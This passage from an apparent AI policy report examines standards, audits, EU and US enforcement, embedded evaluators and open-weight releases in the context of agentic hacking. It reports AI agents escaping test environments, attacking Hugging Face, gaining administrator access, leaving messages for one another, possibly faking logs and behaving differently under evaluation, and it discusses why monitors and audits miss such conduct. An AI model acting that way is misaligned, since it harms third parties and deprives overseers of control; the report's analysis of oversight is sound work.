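| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | 22 January 2026; version 1.5 on 20 May, updated 5 June | Limits on agents, accountable people, technical controls and informed users | No |
| Five Eyes guidance | May 2026 | Secure design and operation of agents; use only for low-risk tasks | No |

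### Whether standards are faster than laws

IMDA revised its framework less than four months after launching it, using feedback from more than 60 companies. Hacking ability takes about that long to reach open-weight models. EN 18286, by contrast, took roughly three years to go from the Commission's request to citation. The AI Act took about as long to go from proposal to entry into force, while California passed SB 53 and put it into effect in one year.

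A single agency can publish voluntary guidance quickly. A harmonised standard takes longer because companies can rely on it in a dispute with a regulator, so national bodies must agree on it and it must then pass a legal check. So far, no AI standard has been both quick to produce and legally important. Revising a harmonised standard may be quicker than writing the first one, but the revised version will need a new citation before it gives the same legal protection.

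In May 2026 the Five Eyes agencies recommended human approval before high-risk steps, such as sending data out of a network, and logs that agents could not alter. The guidance was written mainly for organisations that use agents, but it also covers developers and their test environments. It came early enough to help before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but OpenAI was not obliged to follow it. The minimum controls due under the White House accord could turn some of this advice into a commitment.

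Large companies also have an advantage in writing formal standards, because they can pay experts to attend meetings for years. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, concerns the transparency of the European process and the range of experts on the AI committee. The work is also difficult to follow from outside. An article on the AI Standards Hub says that getting a clear picture used to require "insider access to committee meetings" or piecing together minutes and drafts.

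None of this proves that large companies have weakened the European drafts, and standards committees need what those companies' engineers know about AI systems. But a company benefits if a standard requires something it already does and its smaller competitors do not. Giving the late drafts to a small group of experts may have saved time, but it also left the work to fewer people.

Immature testing methods are a more basic problem. The Five Eyes agencies warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of security tests for agents, and that the tests only partly reflect real use. Agents may also behave differently when being evaluated. In a review of 116 papers, Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, such as a malicious document that corrupts an agent's memory and affects its decisions weeks later. A standard could require agents to resist such attacks,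 but testers would have no accepted way to check whether they do.

I think this is a reason to start with the controls around the agent. A tester can already check whether an agent has its own key, whether it can edit its logs and how long it takes to stop. These checks don't require measuring the model's intentions. They would miss some failures but give buyers and courts something definite to ask about.

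Users of open-weight models can ignore a standard more easily than customers of a closed service can. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cloud provider's terms of service and usage logs do not carry over when somebody runs a model locally. A criminal running GLM-5.3 has no reason to follow the requirements above, but an honest company can still meet nearly all of them because permissions, logs and approvals are mostly handled outside the model.

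Standards for the systems that agents try to enter may therefore do more to stop criminals. A bank can refuse a payment request from an agent without a recognised identity, whichever model the agent uses. This check works only if many banks and software makers accept the same form of identity, and Zhang and colleagues find that several promising defences depend on coordination that does not yet exist. The check also does little to stop an agent that poses as a human customer or exploits a flaw in the bank's software.

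## Inspection, audits and enforcement

A technical standard does little if nobody checks whether companies follow it. To check a developer's claims, a regulator needs the legal power to demand evidence, access to models and records, staff who can understand them, and tests that stay informative as agents change. An agency without engineers could receive all 141,006 test records that Anthropic searched in July and still miss the six runs that mattered. Skilled researchers without legal powers can study only what a company agrees to show them.

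### The EU's powers and first requests

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has had the power to investigate and fine developers. Fines can reach 3% of turnover, which would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier mentioned this power on 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, but reserved it for "extreme cases". A recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

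Enforcement usually begins with formal requests for information from the Commission. Companies must answer these, and one that ignores a first request can receive a second, with a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing a request is punishable on its own. The Commission can therefore penalise a developer for hiding information about a model without first proving that the model is dangerous.

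The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the office's approach before then as "very cooperative". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

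OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the agent incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, as Constantin reported in October, citing Euronews. The Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June, contributed some of the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every time a model breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since.

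Asking about every breach partly makes up for the narrow definition of a serious incident. A company can decide not to report an escape because nobody can show any harm, but that reason does not excuse it from answering a question about all escapes. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked for more details in November, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

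By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg reported that it was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and might begin in December or January, but a spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office was still gathering information. That is a reasonable pace for building a case that may end up in court. But open-weight models take about the same time to match closed ones on narrow hacking tasks, so a fine would mostly affect how developers handle later models.

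The case may also fail for legal reasons. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during tests. But Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the AI Office has strong powers to inspect products but weak powers to inspect the tests in which most of the known intrusions began.

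### Who does the checking in Europe

The EU unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR has placed six people at Anthropic alone. Matching that at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take the whole unit, leaving nobody for Mistral, Z.ai or Moonshot.

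The AI Office can get some outside help. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, according to Mätzler. It also plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Few organisations have the skills to evaluate these models, and most of those that do need the developers' cooperation to do it.

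For now, the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil-society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, ask EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. Computing use is a good place to start because it determines whether the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and a developer that understated it could avoid most of the questions that would expose the mistake.

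National authorities have most of the responsibility for enforcing the rules on high-risk systems, such as an agent that screens job applicants. Member states were slow to set up these authorities, and the postponement of the high-risk rules gives them more time. The extra time will help little unless a country uses it to hire people who can examine an agent's logs, because employers there would otherwise have detailed duties but no realistic prospect of an inspection.

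### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* set out in 2025. So far the state has relied much more on trust than on verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the organisations and methods for verification.

Two months after the governor signed SB 53, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The paper objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI was arguing against using SB 53 as a national model and had good reason to stress its weaknesses, but events in 2026 largely supported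 its objection. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Mission Local, after the companies had made it public. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success.

Illinois's audits will take place every year from 2028, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Yearly audits are well suited to finding weak procedures. An auditor at OpenAI could have asked who receives security alerts, who has the authority to stop a test, and whether that person also hears about earlier warnings. Auditors could have asked Anthropic and Meta how they knew their contractor's test machines were offline. These questions are useful whichever model the company is testing.

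The audits are much less suited to detecting an agent's misconduct as it happens. An auditor who finished work at OpenAI at the end of April 2026 would have missed the first message the agents left for one another, less than two weeks later, and the next audit would not have begun until 2027.

California is now moving in the same direction. The State Assembly's analysis of a bill called SB 813 noted that the state had not yet enacted any independent audit requirement for AI, although legislators had proposed several. Governor Newsom has since signed that bill, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. These laws help to create a supply of auditors, and recommendations that the state published on 18 November would create demand for them.

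According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards itself, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and maintain a verified plan for shutting down a model. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

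The plan brings back much of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It goes further by letting the state order a shutdown, but legislators would still have to pass it. If they introduced a bill in January 2027 and it moved as fast as SB 53, it would take effect in January 2028, when Illinois's audits begin.

Shutdown orders are useful only if officials know something has gone wrong. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, neither company knew whose agents they were, so nobody could have told California which model to stop. An order might have helped a week earlier, after the agents caused an outage at OpenAI and before the company resumed its tests. To issue one then, the state would also have needed the wider incident reporting that its new plan proposes.

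### The White House accord

The White House accord moves faster than any of these laws, but its outside auditors are due by 31 December 2026, a month before the minimum standards they would audit against. The auditors could use that month to learn how each company works, but a company that wanted an easy audit could also choose its auditor first and then help set the standards.

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to accounting rules that their clients did not write, and can lose their licences if they ignore obvious fraud. The accord creates no comparable penalty for an AI auditor that overlooks a problem. The accord's main advantage is that it should put outside auditors into the largest American developers at least a year before Illinois requires them.

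### Access on the developer's terms

OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face intrusion shows how much a company can limit an outside review when access is voluntary. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study 18 days, about a quarter of the 70 days between the first known sign of trouble, in May, and its discovery that its own agents were responsible. The review left out the early warning signs and the days after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

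The researchers agreed not to examine how OpenAI responded, how well its safeguards had worked or how far the security failures went, according to Mission Local. They could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June or why the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that their report barely touched on OpenAI's "organizational failures". Those failures may matter most to a regulator because they can outlast the models involved. The company has published its own account of the signals it missed, which the review does not independently check. An authority with the power to demand documents can look beyond the dates a company chooses.

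Anthropic has a broader arrangement with METR, under which six METR employees study the company's risks over a longer period instead of reviewing one event. In October 2026 Anthropic gave them workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The company is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

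The first results show that a developer's right to redact can keep important evidence out of a published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

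That is a serious reason when open-weight developers are only months behind. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when other experts' opinions would be most valuable. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see which evidence is missing, but they cannot assess it themselves. A sensible compromise would be to send the full version to a public authority that must keep it confidential.

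OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), the company says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. If an assessor has found that agents are getting out of a test environment, a month's delay could leave the next victim without a warning, though a delay can be harmless if the finding is a general weakness in how the company works.

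| Arrangement | Who checks the developer | Legally required? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office, with help from outside experts | Yes | Since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can seek penalties | Yes | Since 1 January 2026 |
| California's November recommendations | Independent testers, against standards set by the state | Only if legislators adopt them | No date |
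| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor, every year | Yes | From 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal team and an outside auditor that the company hires | No | In place by 31 December 2026 |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR employees | No | Since October 2026 |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four organisations, within agreed scopes | No | Agreements announced in November 2026 |

The EU may soon say more about what it expects from such arrangements. In January 2027 the AI Office will hold a workshop on evaluators who have employee-like access to a developer. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about when and for how long a company may redact or delay a report, whether evaluators should be able to publish a list of the access it refused them, and how to settle disputes when an evaluator wants to widen the scope partway through. A rule on widening the scope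 would have helped METR and Redwood if they had found evidence leading back to May.

Open-weight models are easier to inspect because outsiders can test them without the developer's permission. CAISI and AISI tested GLM-5.2 this way, and no one could redact their results. But downloading the weights doesn't give inspectors access to the developer's internal tests, security alerts or unreleased models. If Z.ai's agents had broken out of a test environment in 2026, inspectors could not have learned of it from GLM-5.2's weights.

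### Why test results go out of date

Regulators often inspect a product once and assume that later copies will behave the same way. This works fairly well for a toaster, but not for an agent whose model, tools and settings keep changing.

Testing every version of an agent in advance is not realistic. If an agent has 20 optional tools that a customer can turn on or off, there are more than a million possible combinations, even before anyone changes the model or the instructions. Testers can try the riskiest combinations, such as an agent that can both read strangers' emails and make payments, but a customer may still choose one the testers did not think of.

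Inspectors' tests can also miss rare failures. Anthropic found six intrusions in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An inspector who ran 1,000 tests under the same conditions would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one intrusion, and would have needed roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. The true number is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that the runs were independent, and four of the six intrusions involved the same target. For failures this rare, searching the developer's existing records is much more practical than repeating the tests.

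A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, so an inspector who sees it behave well in an obviously artificial test cannot be sure that it would do the same in a customer's network. A model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did, may also take risks that it would otherwise avoid.

Inspectors can make tests more realistic, run them without warning and compare the results with records of ordinary use. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has also stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. But developers can train for a test that everyone can repeat, so inspectors need to keep some of their tests secret and replace them regularly.

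The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Continuous monitoring

The alternative to periodic testing is to watch agents while they work. Software flags suspicious actions, and people investigate the alerts. Commission officials said in July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). But OpenAI already had such a tool, and staff let the test continue after it raised an alert in June. An on-site evaluator with the right to see alerts could at least have asked why the test was still running, and a regulator with the legal power to stop it could have done so.

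The staff time needed to review test records depends largely on how much of the work software can do. If a person spent five minutes on each of Anthropic's 141,006 test records, the review would take about 11,750 hours, or nearly seven people working for a year. That is almost a fifth of the staff in the AI Office's unit, for one company's past tests. If software instead flagged all six intrusions and wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, a person would have about 147 cases to review, which would take roughly a month at an hour each. The hard part is building software that reliably flags the intrusions, even when agents fake their logs.

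Monitoring also threatens privacy. A regulator that could read everything customers send to their agents would see medical questions, legal advice and companies' unpublished plans, and criminals and foreign governments would have good reason to break into its systems. This is a strong objection to giving governments a live feed of ordinary use. It is much weaker for developers' internal tests, which should contain little customer data. Most of the known intrusions of 2026 also began in such tests, so a regulator could start there. For agents in everyday use, customers could keep their own logs, which the regulator would request only after an incident. Evaluators could examine the most sensitive records on the developer's premises, so that there is no second copy to steal.

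Regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to guard against. The risk grows when inspectors spend years inside one company, get to know its staff and need its goodwill to do their work. METR now has access at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and losing either would damage its research. Its openness about Anthropic's redactions suggests that it can still criticise a company that hosts it, but a less established evaluator might hesitate to publish something that could end its access.

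People also move between the industry and those who oversee it. Since working on the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one author has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author has joined the California office that receives incident reports. These moves spread useful knowledge and don't discredit the report, but they show how few experts there are. A strict ban on hiring people with industry experience would leave regulators with few candidates who understood what they were inspecting.

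Some narrower protections seem worthwhile. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The European Commission has suggested cooling-off periods before evaluators can take a job with the company, and rotation of individual evaluators. Each rotation loses some expertise, so it probably works better to rotate evaluators after two or three years than after six months.

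Inspectors' independence depends largely on who pays them and who controls their access. New York's charge on large developers makes the industry pay for oversight without letting each company choose its own inspector. A legal right of access would remove an even stronger pressure, the threat of being shut out. Anthropic and OpenAI can currently decline to renew an agreement with an evaluator whose findings they dislike, whereas a company that shut out the AI Office would risk a fine.

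## Slowing the spread and preparing for it

An inspector can question OpenAI about a test, but nobody can inspect every criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on rented chips. Even without supervising everyone, developers and governments can delay wide access to a dangerous ability, and potential victims can use that time to prepare. The delays so far have ranged from a couple of weeks to a few months.

### Restricted release

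Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. It expected other developers to reach the same hacking ability soon, and wanted the people who maintain important software to find the flaws in it first. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws. Fasano's team also considers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in mid-August, comparable to Mythos Preview at building attacks. If they are right, the defenders' head start lasted a little over four months. Barry's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind suggests it may have been somewhat longer.

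Restricted release works only until a competitor offers something similar or a spy steals the weights. Within about a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could use, had completed the same simulated network attack as Mythos Preview. From then on, an attacker who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards had much less need of Mythos Preview.

The approach also leaves one company to decide who counts as a trusted defender. The maker of a popular browser is an obvious choice, but the company could easily leave out a small firm that writes software for hospital pumps.

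### Holding back weights and training data

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights and cited safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly doing this, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The delay was probably no more than a few weeks, because the weights had already been public for over a month when Lambert wrote an article earlier in the autumn, which he quotes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

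While Z.ai alone ran the model, it could still screen requests and monitor the model's work. A longer delay before others could run it would help more, but Z.ai would risk losing customers to competitors that didn't wait. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described Chinese developers as "forging ahead" while some American ones slowed their releases.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. AISI found that the released model still matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Developers release new models every few months,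 so losing a sixth of one model's gain probably amounts to weeks of delay.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, finds it unusual for a launch announcement to give such a frank account of reducing a model's hacking ability. Moonshot launched the model on 23 October and promised on its Kimi blog to release the weights by 4 November. During those 12 days, customers could use the model, but nobody outside the company could study its weights.

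Filtering is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. A user can remove trained refusals fairly easily, but a model that never learned a skill has to be taught it, which takes suitable data and more computation. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly note that "unlearning", which removes knowledge from a finished model, is harder to undo than refusals. Filtering is therefore a bigger obstacle to a petty criminal than to a state's hackers, who have the data and the chips. It also makes the model less useful to a security team, which needs to understand attacks to stop them.

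### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which limits how much computation Chinese developers can use. In the simple model of budgets and efficiency described earlier, if efficiency triples every year, a developer with half as much computation reaches any given level of capability roughly seven and a half months later. The real delay is probably shorter, because Chinese developers have caught up much faster than that model predicts. They may also be able to rent chips in other countries.

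Chip controls do very little about models that are already public, because some of them can run on a single graphics card, and export licences won't stop a criminal from buying one. In *a year to fix security*, a software developer who writes as jyn cites a test in which GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller version of the model, ran on a card costing about $6,000. It produced around 20 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which is fast enough to be useful.

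Whether the controls are working depends on their goal, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little agreement" on what that is. The controls can plausibly keep some developers away from the frontier for a while, but they are unsuited to keeping criminals from getting the hacking ability that frontier models had a year ago.

A government can also restrict exports of a model. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, mentions a June 2026 restriction that effectively banned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 soon after. It was weaker than Claude Fable 5, but it gave foreign customers a capable alternative.

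China could do more than the United States to slow the spread of open-weight models, because its companies make the best ones. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and its commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The draft also doesn't cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

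ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the draft came out. The controls would slow the spread of a dangerous open model only if officials were willing to refuse or delay its licence, and the draft treats open source favourably, which suggests that they would rarely do so.

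### The adaptation buffer

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that keeping dangerous AI away from malicious people for good is the wrong aim. These delays look like failures if judged against that aim. She distinguishes policies that target the frontier as it moves from policies that target a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a government can keep track of them. But the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability keeps falling, so a government that wanted to restrict it permanently would have to watch more and more people.

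Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Such a system would be intrusive and ineffective.

She proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", the time between a clear warning that an ability is coming and the day malicious users can get it. If defenders learned what was coming when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and criminals could download something similar by early September, the buffer was about five months.

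Developers can delay the end of the buffer by holding back weights for a time, and they can start it sooner by giving an earlier warning. Earlier warning has received less attention but may have fewer drawbacks. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it, and confidentially notifying software makers during that time would have lengthened the buffer without denying anyone access to a model.

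Toner suggests that governments use the time to train the operators of power and water systems, get new defensive tools into common use and plan for recovery from large attacks. For biological risks, she mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. She presents these as examples and leaves specialists to decide on the right list.

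She acknowledges that the strategy could fail. The buffer may be too short, several threats may arrive at once, or somebody may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

The idea also offers little protection against frontier agents that escape their developers' control. Toner limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that society could adapt to a loss of control. The Hugging Face intrusion supports her caution, because a model that OpenAI never released led the attack. Hugging Face had to defend itself before the ability had spread, so a delay in publishing weights would not have helped, although better defences would have.

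### Avoiding, resisting and repairing harm

To organise the preparation, Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restricted release and export controls act on development or spread. Adaptation assumes that both will happen and acts on the later steps, much as flood defences limit the damage from climate change without reducing emissions.

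For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping somebody will give away a password. Avoidance means making the attempt harder or less attractive, perhaps by keeping staff contact details off the internet. Defence means making the attempt fail, through training, warnings and tight limits on who can open secret files. Remedy means limiting the damage after a successful theft. The company could have planted false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer wouldn't know which to trust.

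The table applies the scheme to a gang that uses an AI agent to encrypt a hospital's files and demand a ransom. The last column gives a rough judgement of what the hospital and the authorities could do within about five months.

| Type of measure | Examples | Possible in five months? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Police in several countries cooperate to catch ransomware gangs; cloud companies cut off customers who attack others | Partly. Cloud companies can act quickly, but international agreements usually take years |
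| Defence | The hospital installs security fixes sooner and separates medical devices from its office network | Partly. It can speed up fixes, but old scanners may never receive any |
| Remedy | Staff keep offline copies of patient records and practise working on paper | Mostly |

Much of what a hospital can do quickly is remedy, which gets less attention than new defensive AI. Offline backups also work whichever model the gang used, and they protect against an agent that deletes files by accident.

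Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. They define resilience as society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also put resilience at the centre of managing AI risk. The cycle can be very slow. Governments did little about smoking for decades after people understood its harm. With hacking, defenders would have to complete a cycle in less than a year, then start again when the next model arrived.

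### Whether a few months are enough

Mozilla's use of Mythos Preview shows how much a capable defender can do with early access. With its help, Mozilla fixed 271 security bugs in version 150 of its Firefox browser, 180 of which it rated high severity. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from about 20 to 30 a month in 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

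Access to the model was only part of the reason. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives equal credit to its engineers' better methods for directing AI models and filtering out useless results. Mozilla also had people to deal with the results. In an earlier project, its staff encouraged Anthropic to send findings in bulk without checking each one, and Anthropic sent 112 reports. A volunteer who maintains a small program at weekends would hardly have time to go through so many.

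Across all the software that Anthropic's models have examined, they have found flaws much faster than maintainers have fixed them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) covers a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. The ledger must leave out some repairs, because Mozilla alone made more than 217. Even so, the backlog is large, and a criminal with a similar model might independently find any of the flaws in it.

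A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies often have to test an update first, in case it crashes their systems, and that many updates require downtime. Most attacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed.

#### The Firefox experiment

Attackers can also turn a fix into an attack before the fix ships, as GLM-5.3 did in the Firefox tests by Ament and colleagues. It broke into all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. In the June tests that Axios describes, the closed Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working attacks. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, achieved something comparable less than five months later.

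Each attack cost about $1,000, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox project, including preparation and earlier trials. They allowed the model up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. No company that hosted GLM-5.3 for them, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, and a criminal could make the same claim.

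The experiment has limits. The researchers spent around $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome, which failed, possibly because of Chrome's defences or the way they directed the model. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious page. The researchers do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

Still, the result is discouraging. Mozilla had used its early access about as well as anyone could expect, yet six months later an open-weight model could break into each new version of Firefox. Clearing a backlog of old flaws does not solve the problem, because every later fix can reveal the flaw it repairs.

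The remedy is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but if Mozilla publishes a fix just after a release, users may wait almost seven days for it, while an attack may be ready in one or two. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This change is realistic for a browser that updates itself, but much harder for a factory that stops its machines for maintenance twice a year.

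Some attackers already exploit flaws within a day of their disclosure. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and one in another program, Marimo, in under ten. Researchers who find a flaw have long given the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before going public. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that security expert Himanshu Anand thinks this custom no longer makes sense. One reason is that waiting is safe only if nobody else is likely to have found the same flaw, and many people can now search with the same models.

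#### The share of flaws that attackers use

By one measure, defenders seem to be coping. More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, but the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The figures come from VulnCheck, which attributes most of the rise in discoveries to AI.

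The share of recorded flaws that attackers used held steady while the total doubled. This implies that attackers used about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with about 700 of those from 2025. If attackers had been too busy to use the extra flaws, the share would have fallen. These figures do not show how much of the increase was due to AI, or how much damage the attacks did.

If attackers use only about one flaw in 70, a hospital that could predict which flaws they will use would have to make far fewer urgent repairs. Such predictions may become less reliable as attacks get cheaper, because an attacker who can build one for $1,000 has less reason to be selective.

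### The dispute over open weights

The strongest objection to publishing a dangerous model is that it can't be undone. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, emphasises defence. His company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion after closed models had refused to help, and he argues that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated. One investigation cannot support a figure in the millions, but it does show that a closed model's safeguards can hinder a victim during an emergency. Axios reports that Z.ai claims its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws.

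Open models also have benefits unrelated to hacking. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for them, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Businesses can run open models on their own computers, usually at lower cost, and adapt them to their work. Researchers can study them without asking the developer's permission.

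The best-known people in the dispute have money at stake. Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to people who train and run them. Dario Amodei, who urges caution, runs Anthropic, which loses business when customers switch to a free model. These interests don't make either man wrong, but they are a reason to prefer evidence from people who sell neither chips nor AI models.

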